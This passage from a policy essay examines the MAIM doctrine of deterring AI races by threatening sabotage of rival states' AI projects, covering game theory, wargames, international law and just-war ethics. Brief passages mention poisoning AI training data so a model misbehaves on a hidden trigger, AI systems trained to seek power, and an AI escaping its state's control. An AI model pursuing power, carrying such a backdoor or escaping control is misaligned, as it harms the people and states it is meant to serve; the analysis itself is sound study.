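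Better security could bring war closer by removing the milder forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a well-funded lab might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix bugs, while better surveillance made covert sabotage harder. If hackers and insiders could no longer get in, missiles might be the only way left to maintain the threat.

Some states could lose the ability to hack rival labs sooner than others. For example, Russia might become unable to hack American labs while the United States could still hack Russian ones. Cyberattacks may also be too weak to stop a large project even now. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they have seldom had much impact in wars, including those involving leading cyber powers. Delaney suggests that a country that preferred MAIM to a race should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that its rivals would have less need for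 missiles.

Each of these precautions gives the rival a reason to act sooner, perhaps on weak evidence, while it still can. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The comparison with nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert goes a little too far, because leaders might have minutes to respond to an incoming missile, while in most forecasts a recursion lasts months or years. But a government could still feel that it had to decide at once if its rival was about to upgrade its security or finish a bunker.

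*Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that rivalry under MAIM would also make AI systems more inclined to seek power, because states would train them to prevail over powerful opponents. But the paper says it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this risk, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

### Whether these pressures would exist without MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM, and Mazarr partly agrees. Mazarr writes that either country might be tempted to undermine its rival's AI industry if it came to believe that AI would bring a quick and decisive advantage. That temptation could arise without a doctrine of sabotage.

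An announced escalation ladder could prevent some misunderstandings. Lonergan notes that American strategists tend to think deterrence has failed once anyone uses force, while Russian strategists think it continues across peace and war. Without an announced ladder, Washington might mistake a Russian warning shot at a data centre for the start of a war.

The ladder is less useful for judging the AI project itself. A government may know exactly how its rival will respond to a recursion but be unable to show that it hasn't started one. Delaney compares vague AI red lines with NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its jets shot down, but it would probably intrude more often if it knew that NATO would never shoot. However, both sides can see a jet on radar, and the pilot can turn back within minutes, while an AI lab's rival may be unable to see that the lab has backed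 away from a red line.

A state in a simple race worries about falling behind, and under MAIM it also has to worry about being attacked for getting ahead. *Against racing to AGI* finds that both racing and threats of sabotage raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but doesn't determine which raises it more.

### A game of waiting and striking

A simple game shows how the fear of attack can lead to an attack. Two states each have an advanced AI project and must decide at the same time whether to sabotage the other's. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the game is symmetric.

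| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 4 | 0 |
| State strikes | 3 | 1 |

Both states do best if they leave each other alone, which is worth 4 to each. A state that strikes a waiting rival gets 3, because it has removed a danger but made an enemy. If both strike, each gets 1, and a state that waits while its rival strikes gets 0. If the rival waits with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and striking is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so waiting is better only if p is more than 1/2. Neither state therefore wants to attack a rival it trusts, but each will attack if it thinks the other is more likely than not to strike.

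How much each state must trust the other depends heavily on the value of striking first. If that value rises from 3 to 3.5, each state must be 67% confident that the other will wait, compared with only 33% if it falls to 2.

One state's mistakes can therefore give the other a reason to attack. Suppose Beijing has seen nothing alarming in American labs but thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington has misread a Chinese project and is about to sabotage it, and a 60% chance that Washington will wait. Beijing should wait if striking first is worth 3 but strike if it is worth 3.5, even though neither country has a dangerous project.

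Hendrycks and Khoja could object that waiting is worth less than 4 once the rival has begun an intelligence recursion. If the value of waiting falls to 3, waiting is never the better choice, however much the state trusts its rival not to strike. MAIM is meant to keep builders from pushing the value down that far. But a government that wrongly believed a recursion had begun would respond the same way.

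MAIM's stabilising measures can both weaken and strengthen the incentive to strike first. Remote data centres and limited attacks would make being struck less disastrous. If that outcome were worth 0.5 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged, each state would need only 33% confidence that the other would hold back. But the same measures also make striking first more attractive. If the value of a first strike also rose to 3.5, the required confidence would return to its original level of 50%.

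A treaty such as the one Scher and colleagues propose would help mainly through inspections, which could make each side more confident that the other saw no reason to strike. It could also make attacking a state that had kept to the limit less attractive, because the attacker would lose the support of other members. If that cut the value of a first strike to 2, 33% confidence would be enough. A state that broke the limit would lose this protection, and one that never joined might not have it.

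Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, would reduce what an attacker gains. If the victim could always hit back, a state that struck first would get a payoff of 1, the same as if both had struck, and each side would need only 25% confidence. This version may be more realistic than the original game, because sabotaging an AI project normally leaves the victim's missiles and hackers intact. Covert sabotage is an exception, because a victim that can't identify the attacker doesn't know whom to hit. Mazarr's pledge not to attack would also raise p if the rival believed it.

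Hardening helps most if both countries do it at a similar pace. If only one does, its rival may expect a recursion it can no longer stop, and so value waiting less. If the value of waiting fell to 3.5 while a first strike was still worth 3, the rival would need to be 67% confident, rather than 50%, that the other country wouldn't strike before it chose to wait.

### What other models conclude

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, a bleaker result than the waiting game's. The waiting game becomes just as bleak if striking a peaceful rival is worth more than 4, because then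 no amount of trust makes waiting worthwhile. The two games therefore differ in whether a government prefers an undamaged rival or a sabotaged one.

Root then adds powerful new weapons from AI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the option of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayal later. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

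Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study how fast states choose to build AI. In their model, two countries with the same information choose simultaneously between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, the countries are more likely to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

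*Against racing to AGI* also starts from a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper lowers the payoff when both race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

On those numbers, a state still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The threat of sabotage could change this. If it cut the value of racing alone to 2, a state would do better to hold back whenever it was more than 50% confident that its rival would too. MAIM has this advantage even if no one carries out an attack.

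But the two games interact. The threat discourages racing only if each state believes the other is ready to strike, and that same belief lowers p in the game of waiting and striking. If p is low enough, it is better to strike first. MAIM works best if each state believes its rival would strike if it crossed the line but not otherwise. This requires each government to know where the line is and to trust its rival to recognise when nobody has crossed it.

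Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the two governments would have good reason to slow down even if neither threatened the other's data centres. In Abraham and colleagues' model, however, countries may race even when they think the risks outweigh the benefits of being first. In Root's opening model, cooperation would be better for both countries, but neither has a reason to choose it alone.

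Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these games, so more careful calculation won't settle the disagreement. A government convinced that a race would be catastrophic even for the winner should find Martin and Kelly's conclusion easy to accept, but one that expects to win safely probably won't, and it may need a threat or an enforceable agreement before it slows down.

### What simulations show

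Simulations let people make these choices under pressure, without assigning a number to every outcome. In the board game Intelligence Rising, typically four teams represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

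The developers published those findings in 2024, before anyone had proposed MAIM. The findings therefore partly support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that governments would feel pressure to attack even without a formal doctrine of sabotage. They don't show whether an announced escalation ladder would have made the players more careful.

The game's purpose also affects how far its results can be trusted. It is meant both to explore possible futures and to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players told to think about transformative AI may take it more seriously than real officials would. They may also be more willing to order an attack, because they risk nothing by doing so.

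In the exercises that Abecassis describes, sabotage between the United States and China was common but didn't stop either side's AI development. Intelligence Rising produced a similar result for chips: disrupting their supply slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. If real governments behaved the same way, MAIM could expose them to the dangers of repeated attacks without causing the long delay it is supposed to cause. But the exercises were few, and designers decide in advance how much damage an attack can do, so a game whose rules let companies rebuild quickly will make sabotage look ineffective.

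War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains why it is hard to draw firm conclusions from wargames in general. Most are run only a few times, leave many variables uncontrolled, and lack an adequate comparison group. The players' backgrounds can also bias the results in ways that are hard to measure. If a team of former generals bombs a data centre and a team of diplomats negotiates, it may be impossible to tell whether the scenario or the choice of players led to the different outcomes.

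War on the Rocks says that much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how and why players reach their decisions, which they can explain in the discussion afterwards. A player might say that a cyberattack looked like the first stage of an invasion, or that the team ignored a warning because it seemed like a bluff. Such explanations can reveal dangers that a formal model has left out, though they can't show how often those dangers would arise.

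A more useful experiment would give many similar teams the same crisis and change only the rule for sabotage. Some teams would face a rival that had threatened to attack any recursion, some would face a rival bound by a limit that inspectors checked, and the rest would face a rival that had renounced sabotage. The designers could then compare how often the teams raced, hid their projects or attacked first. They would also need to vary how well each team could see its rival's work, because a government that has to guess what its rival is doing may panic at a threat that would otherwise restrain it.

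## Whether international law permits sabotage before any attack

The steps on MAIM's escalation ladder fall under different rules of international law, and the strictest rules apply to the highest steps. Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, states may not threaten or use force against one another. The exceptions are that the Security Council can authorise force and that a state may defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs" (D’Alessandra, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*).

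A missile strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force, and most lawyers would say the same of a cyberattack that burned one down. The UN Security Council could in principle authorise either. But China, Russia and the United States can each veto its resolutions, so it will not authorise an attack on their AI projects. A state that sabotaged one of those projects would have to claim self-defence to justify the attack legally.

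MAIM has a legal problem even if no state carries out a strike, because the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring readiness to carry it out is an unlawful threat. A government that published an escalation ladder with missile strikes near the top would therefore need to show that the strikes would be lawful. It might face few consequences if it failed to do so, because nuclear powers have made deterrent threats for decades and *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin 2025) describes the law on threats as underdeveloped.

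### How close an attack has to be

*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) describes whether a state may use force before it suffers an attack as one of the most contested questions in this area of law. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The test requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

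Some states, especially in the Global South, reject anticipatory self-defence and think Article 51 requires an actual attack, the lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye. For those who accept anticipatory self-defence, D'Alessandra distinguishes a temporal reading of "imminent", in which the attack is about to arrive, from a contextual reading, in which it may be further off but the state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to avert it. Israel, Britain and Australia have advanced the contextual reading, according to Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*.

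Preventive self-defence, the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent, has very little support. A panel convened by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that a state could act alone against an imminent attack but should take more distant dangers to the Security Council.

### What states said about Osirak and Iran

The clearest precedent on capability is the Security Council's response to Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In Resolution 487, all 15 members, including the United States, condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes the American explanation that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the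 defensive use of force".

The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States weighs against treating a rival's capability alone as grounds for sabotage. The court found no general rule limiting how heavily a state may arm itself. Limits exist only where the state has accepted them, usually by treaty.

Israel made a broader argument in June 2025. According to Völkerrechtsblog, its representative told the Security Council that Iran had enriched uranium to a level with no civilian justification, obstructed inspectors and drawn up plans for warheads. Several Council members nevertheless called the Israeli strikes a clear violation of the Charter, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). Legal experts disagreed about whether this was a last window of opportunity, so the contextual reading was at least taken seriously.

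Legal support was much weaker when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) takes the minority view that those strikes were lawful pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe a broad consensus among international lawyers that the operation was illegal. They had been more sympathetic in 2025, when they thought Israel could claim to be responding to an attack already under way through Iran's proxies. By 2026, ceasefires were in place and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

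The American government's defence may matter more than the lawyers' verdict. In a long justification published in April 2026, the State Department's legal adviser argued that the United States had already been in an armed conflict with Iran for years. The adviser did not claim that an Iranian attack had been imminent, or that Iran's growing capability was reason enough to use force. This was an excellent opportunity to assert a right to use force preventively, and the government did not take it.

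### Whether building a powerful AI could be an imminent attack

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. That term no longer has legal effect under the UN Charter, where the question is whether a rival's AI project amounts to an armed attack or an imminent one.

The best argument that international law could permit sabotage before any attack starts from why states are expected to wait. Waiting gives diplomacy time to work, and a state can usually still defend itself if the attack comes. The second reason fails if the first blow would be decisive. A passage quoted in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, argues that no state can be expected to await an attack that may destroy its capacity for further resistance. If a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power within hours, the last chance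 for self-defence might come before the system existed, perhaps during the intelligence recursion that would produce it.

A rival also would not need to know which weapons the AI would invent. Under a principle quoted in a different issue of *JUSTICE*, an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows where it will happen or what form it will take. But there must still be "a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an armed attack is imminent", which is difficult to show here.

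The contextual reading relaxes the timing requirement for self-defence but still requires an attack to avert. Suppose Chinese intelligence intercepts an American order to use a new AI against China's nuclear forces as soon as it is ready, in about two months. China would fail the *Caroline* test but have a respectable case under the contextual reading, provided that nothing short of force could stop the plan. If the AI would be ready on the same day but no such order existed, China might be just as frightened and have just as little time to act. But it could not point to an attack it was trying to avert, so the AI's capability alone would not justify force in self-defence.

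Some of the harms that MAIM is meant to prevent are not attacks. If China lost its standing as a great power because American companies had much better AI, it would have no claim to self-defence, however severe the loss. A state could also lose control of its own AI system, which might then kill millions of foreigners without the state having decided to attack anyone. Lawyers could argue about whether the system's actions counted as the state's, but it would be very odd to say in advance that the state was about to commit an armed attack by accident.

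The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the most direct legal study of AI sabotage, supports the same view. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's AI development almost certainly does not amount to force against the United States, let alone an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not invoke self-defence against it. They were considering ordinary competition, and their chapter predates the MAIM proposal, so a defender of MAIM could fairly say that an intelligence recursion is a different case. The defender would then have to show what attack the recursion would bring.

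A few scholars would loosen the law further. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue that certain AI systems should be allowed to authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call highly provocative.

Even a state with a good claim that an attack was imminent would have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, and report it to the Security Council immediately. Force is necessary only if peaceful alternatives are exhausted or hopeless. A rival's refusal to accept inspections would not be enough, because failed talks do not create a right of self-defence where no attack is coming. The duty to report is also hard to reconcile with covert operations, because a government that denied destroying a data centre could hardly defend the act to the Council.

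If the saboteur has no right to use force, using it may well give the target a right to respond with force in self-defence. A country that lost a data centre to missiles could defend itself if the attack was grave enough. On the anticipatory view of self-defence, it might be allowed to act before the missiles arrived if it knew they were coming. The saboteur could not justify its attack as pre-empting that response. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich argues, in a passage that D'Alessandra quotes, that a state cannot plead self-defence against a reaction to an attack in which it is itself involved. Hendrycks and Khoja see the builder as the aggressor and the saboteur as the defender, but most lawyers read the Charter in a way that reverses those roles.

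### Covert sabotage below the level of force

The law is much looser on less severe sabotage, where hackers or insiders spoil a model's training without physically damaging anything. Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, would rarely count as force. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet did count as force because it wrecked centrifuges, but no state had said so when Corn and Jensen wrote their essay.

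States have long used sabotage in peacetime. Corn and Jensen recall that in the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union acquire doctored software that led to a major pipeline disaster. They find no rule that makes either cyber sabotage or spying unlawful in itself. They conclude that a carefully designed operation against China's AI data might not break international law, but say they are not recommending one.

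They see the rule against intervention as the main obstacle. A state breaks this rule if it coerces another state on matters that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic or technology policy. Corrupting a dataset is coercive only if the saboteur means to dictate the other state's choices or deprive it of a protected prerogative.

MAIM's deterrent purpose makes its sabotage harder to defend legally. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line, so that it changes course. Damaging a government's projects to change its policy is close to the textbook meaning of coercion. Secretly making a model slightly worse, in the hope that nobody ever noticed, would be easier to defend but would not deter anyone.

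States also disagree about whether hacking that involves neither force nor coercion can violate sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts them into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful. Most Western governments follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide written by legal experts, and ask whether the hacking caused physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interfered with the work of government. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position, which leaves its hackers more freedom.

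The same operation can be lawful or unlawful depending on which state judges it. If Chinese hackers copied an American lab's training logs, France would see a violation of international law and Britain would not. If they switched off the cooling and ruined the chips, nearly every state would see one. Poisoned data is harder to classify because the model may behave normally until a hidden trigger appears months or years later. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for just $60.

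The permissive position now works against the countries that hold it. Washington and London describe AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, but neither has a clear basis for calling it unlawful if a rival steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or poisons its data. China has the opposite problem because it has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, while most outside assessments rank it among the most active intruders into foreign networks. If Beijing sabotaged an American lab, it would be violating the sovereignty rule it promotes, which Washington has declined to endorse.

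### Countermeasures and necessity

A state may sometimes break a rule because another state broke one first, which lawyers call a countermeasure. For example, a state that was unlawfully hacked might hack back to make the intruder stop. Countermeasures can't involve force, and they should be reversible where possible, since their purpose is to bring the other state back into compliance.

Countermeasures require a prior wrongful act by the target state. Corn and Jensen consider whether China's AI research might be an unlawful intervention in American affairs and conclude that in most cases it is not. A state that sabotaged a rival's intelligence recursion would therefore usually be responding to lawful conduct, and could not justify the sabotage as a countermeasure.

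*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle and human rights law already oblige states to address the existential threat from AI, and to cooperate in doing so. If that is right, a government that let a reckless project go ahead might be breaking international law even without a new treaty. But the paper proposes bringing cases before human rights tribunals, which is very different from letting each government decide for itself that a rival has failed in its duties and sabotage the rival's labs.

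A treaty would change the legal position more reliably. Under MIRI's draft, a member that exceeded the training limit would commit a wrongful act, and the other members could respond with cyber sabotage that fell short of force. This justification would not apply to a state outside the treaty, because that state would not have breached any obligation under it.

The treaty could provide less legal justification for airstrikes. *Article XII*, a version of the draft published online by If Anyone Builds It, invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and declares that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every member. Members can agree to this among themselves, but they can't expand their right of self-defence against a country that never signed, because obligations under the Charter override those in other treaties. Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements tend to leave the possibility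 of force implicit, and that they stated it explicitly because clarity strengthens deterrence. Doing so also makes the conflict with the Charter harder to overlook.

Treaty members are in a different position from non-members because a state can consent to force on its own territory. But it is doubtful whether a signature given years earlier still counts as consent if the government objects when force is used. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop atrocities, but members have not developed this power in practice.

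A state that cannot point to a treaty or a wrongful act could plead necessity. Under Article 25 of the UN's articles on state responsibility, it may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and if it does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The peril need not be anybody's fault. Lawyers often cite the example of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and which Britain bombed to limit the oil spill.

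The plea of necessity fits the fear of losing control of an AI better than any other legal argument, because it does not require the project's owner to be hostile. It might even cover a distant danger, since the ICJ accepted in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. But Hungary lost on this point because the dangers it feared were too uncertain, and experts disagree much more about superintelligence than they did about the Danube. A state that helped to create the peril cannot plead necessity, so a government racing to build superintelligence itself would struggle to use it. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression. At most, it might cover a limited cyber operation by a country that was not racing, against a project that was clearly about to escape control.

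### Data centres as targets in war

Once two states are fighting, a separate body of law governs what they may attack, and it applies equally to the side that started the war. Iran's March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's data centres gave lawyers a real case to examine. The fullest analysis is Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt.

A data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and damaging it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The relevant factor is usually its present or intended future use. A data centre that processes intelligence, helps to plan operations or runs military AI would qualify as a military objective, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel records would not.

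How capable an AI is does not directly determine whether its data centre is a lawful target. A modest model that picks out targets for drones can make its data centre one, while a far more capable model that designs medicines does not. Klonowska and Schmitt write that if a data centre trained a model the military now uses but has since moved on to civilian work, it is no longer a target for having trained it.

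Klonowska and Schmitt require near certainty about future military use, and they do not accept a contract between the company and the armed forces as proof. Under that standard, it would be hard for an attacker to argue that a data centre's intended purpose is military just because a superintelligence would certainly come to be used by the military. Future military use might be easier to show in wartime. If the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan and an American lab was training a model for the US Navy, its data centre would probably be a lawful target, on the same grounds as a shipyard.

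If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. Iranian state television said that the strikes were meant to "identify the role" of the data centres in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish a target's role before firing. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that this is hard because cloud companies move work between sites as demand changes and keep outsiders from seeing what runs where. Intelligence services' difficulty in recognising a dangerous project would therefore also make it harder to attack one lawfully.

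Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use of part of a building makes all of it a target, and that the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that damage against the military gain, and should choose a more precise method, such as a cyber operation, where one is feasible. Moffet and Travers take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, where they say they think strikes on shared data centres will often be indiscriminate. They apply this to Iran's attacks and to the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran. They want states to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings.

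MAIM's defenders also want separate, remote sites, so that an attack kills fewer people. But if states followed that advice, it would be easier to recognise that a data centre doing purely civilian AI research cannot lawfully be bombed.

### Countries that host someone else's data centres

Amazon's data centres were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which had attacked Iran. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) explains that a state may use force in self-defence only against whoever carried out an armed attack, so Iran's dispute with the United States gave it no right to strike civilian sites in the Gulf. But for the American military bases there, according to the article, the main legal question was whether Iran took enough care to protect the people living nearby.

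A state that wanted to stop an American AI project might find parts of it in several such countries. Even if it had a valid claim against the United States, it would need a separate one against each host, and attacking a host without one would start a new armed conflict. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a belligerent may be tempted to attack neutral countries anyway, because they can host the computing that its enemy's forces depend on. Spreading data centres among allies gives the builder legal protection as well as spare capacity, but it exposes the hosts to a risk of attack over projects they do not control and may know little about.

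### Whether the norms will adapt

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such objections that "Norms will adapt to strategic realities". They expect that once security officials grasp what superintelligence means, states will find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's bid for it.

The reactions to the 2026 war, unlike the unanimous vote of 1981, give them some support. Canada and Australia backed the American strikes within hours. Britain, France and Germany said they had taken no part in the strikes but did not condemn them, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security.

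Shany and Cohen suggest that governments may be treating the attack as "illegal but legitimate", as many treated NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Or governments may be returning to a 19th-century right of self-preservation, under which a state's survival came before its other obligations. Such a right would provide almost exactly the legal justification MAIM needs. It has some support in modern law, because the ICJ declined in 1996 to rule out the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival was at stake. Shany and Cohen consider reviving it highly problematic, since any state could invoke it.

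*Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that customary law is not changing. To change it by breaking it, a state has to propose a new rule that other states may also use, and neither the United States nor Israel did. China, Russia and Spain condemned the attack, and most UN members still have good reason to want the ban on force. Some of the allies who kept quiet may have done so only because they feared Donald Trump. The reply draws support from the ICJ's view in the Nicaragua case that a state tends to confirm a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself within the rule's own terms.

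Iran is also a poor comparison for an AI superpower. Its government had called for Israel's destruction for decades and had killed thousands of protesters the month before the war. Allies that forgave the attack on Iran might not forgive a strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. The United States and China both have many trading partners, and the data centre's owner could describe its research as medicine or software.

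The law on covert sabotage may be getting stricter. Kurosaki thinks that custom is drifting toward the French and African position that any unauthorised access is unlawful. He expects AI to speed this up, because governments that used to worry mainly about keeping their hackers free to operate now have models and data of their own to protect. The more valuable they believe AI to be, the more reason they have to want a rule against tampering with it. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, expect the belief that AI is valuable to make sabotage more acceptable.

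MAIM's supporters do have one advantage over the defenders of the Iran war. Because MAIM is mutual, they can propose a general rule that any state may disable any project that bids for dominance, including their own country's. Washington never proposed such a rule for Iran. If the United States and China both publicly accepted this rule, lawyers would have to take it seriously as the beginning of a new norm. Neither government has said that its rival would have the right to attack its data centres.

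## Whether it is just to attack a state for what it could do

An attack can break the law and still be morally right. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor clearly illegal but sees a very strong case that it was legitimate. Iraq was formally at war with Israel, and an official Iraqi newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Bombing the reactor once it was running would have released radioactive material, so Israel believed it was about to lose its only realistic chance to destroy it.

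Israel could cite Iraq's hostility, as well as the reactor itself, to defend its attack on Iraq's reactor. A government that sabotages a rival's AI project purely because of the project's capability has to explain what the rival has done to deserve it.

### Walzer's three marks of a sufficient threat

Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state may strike before an attack is imminent, but only when it faces a "sufficient threat". Such a threat combines a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk.

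Walzer's main example is the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the fighting. But its regular troops could stay on the border indefinitely, while Israel could not keep its reservists in uniform for long. Walzer considers Israel's fear just, since the danger was real, Nasser meant to create it, and Egypt's military moves served no more limited goal.

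The intent behind a superintelligence project would rarely be so clear, because much of the work would look the same whether its owner hoped to cure diseases, sell software or disarm a rival. Walzer does not count political leaders' boastful ranting as a threat unless they also offer injury in some material way. By that standard, Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins would not be a threat, but a plan to use the system against China's nuclear forces would be.

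Walzer also excludes the military preparation typical of an arms race from the threats that justify an attack, unless it breaks a limit that states have agreed on formally or tacitly. So buying chips and training larger models would not justify one. But MAIM's defenders could appeal to the exception for tacit limits. If Washington and Beijing both avoided an intelligence recursion for years, and each understood why the other was holding back, then starting one would break a tacit limit even without a treaty. A red line that only one of them had announced would not be an agreed limit.

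Of the criteria for a just preventive attack, an AI project most easily meets the one that waiting would be dangerous. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) observe that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that the threat had become harder to avert. If AI began to improve itself recursively, a state could face the same dilemma within a few months. If superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects, waiting is less dangerous, and the threatened state can use the time to build the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

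A project that is merely very capable therefore meets at most one of Walzer's three criteria. MAIM's criteria are closer to those of Emer de Vattel, an 18th-century Swiss jurist whose criteria Walzer wanted to tighten.

| Vattel's test | Walzer's test | What would meet Walzer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Past signs of greed and ambition | Current signs of an intent to injure | The owner has ordered plans to use the AI against a rival |
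| An increase in power | Actual preparation for war | The owner's armed forces are preparing to carry out those plans |
| Refusal to give guarantees about the future | Present dangers that are growing | The AI will soon be able to disarm the rival |

A "destabilizing" project is an increase in power. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat a rival's refusal of transparency as evidence of belligerence, much as Vattel treats a refusal to give guarantees.

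### Attacks made to keep a balance of power

European statesmen long defended wars meant to stop any one state from becoming too strong. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer finds that this defence rests on the assumptions that a balance of power preserves liberty and that fighting early, before the balance tips too far, leads to smaller losses.

MAIM relies on both assumptions. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as "an effort to maintain some balance of power". The assumption that acting early is easier is also unusually plausible for AI, since wrecking a training run should be much easier than fighting a state that already has superintelligence.

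Walzer rejects attacking a state for what it could do because it means killing soldiers who "may or may not represent a distant danger" and who have so far done nothing threatening. The attacker may also be wrong about the danger. In the War of the Spanish Succession, a coalition fought to keep France from dominating Spain, and Vattel later concluded that the allies had been too suspicious. Edmund Burke thought wars for the balance of power were generally fruitless.

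A cyberattack that kills nobody largely avoids Walzer's complaint about the soldiers. MAIM's defenders could answer Burke that ordinary balances of power keep shifting, whereas superintelligence might end the balance for good, so preventing it once would be worth a great deal. But if each act of sabotage delays the rival by only a few months, the saboteur has to keep attacking, and Burke's objection applies again.

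The philosopher David Luban (2016; first published in English in 2004) rejects a general right to attack emerging threats because it would make wars too frequent and too routine. But he would permit preventive war, under certain conditions, against a rogue state. He identifies such a state by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology and a growing capacity to attack. Together, these traits can make a distant attack about as probable as an imminent one.

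Capability is only one of those signs, so Luban's exception would not cover most AI projects. Luban also excludes threats to a country's hopes of a higher standard of living and threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts. The second exclusion seems to rule out attacking a state to prevent an AI accident, though one could reply that the state would start the recursion deliberately even if it lost control by accident.

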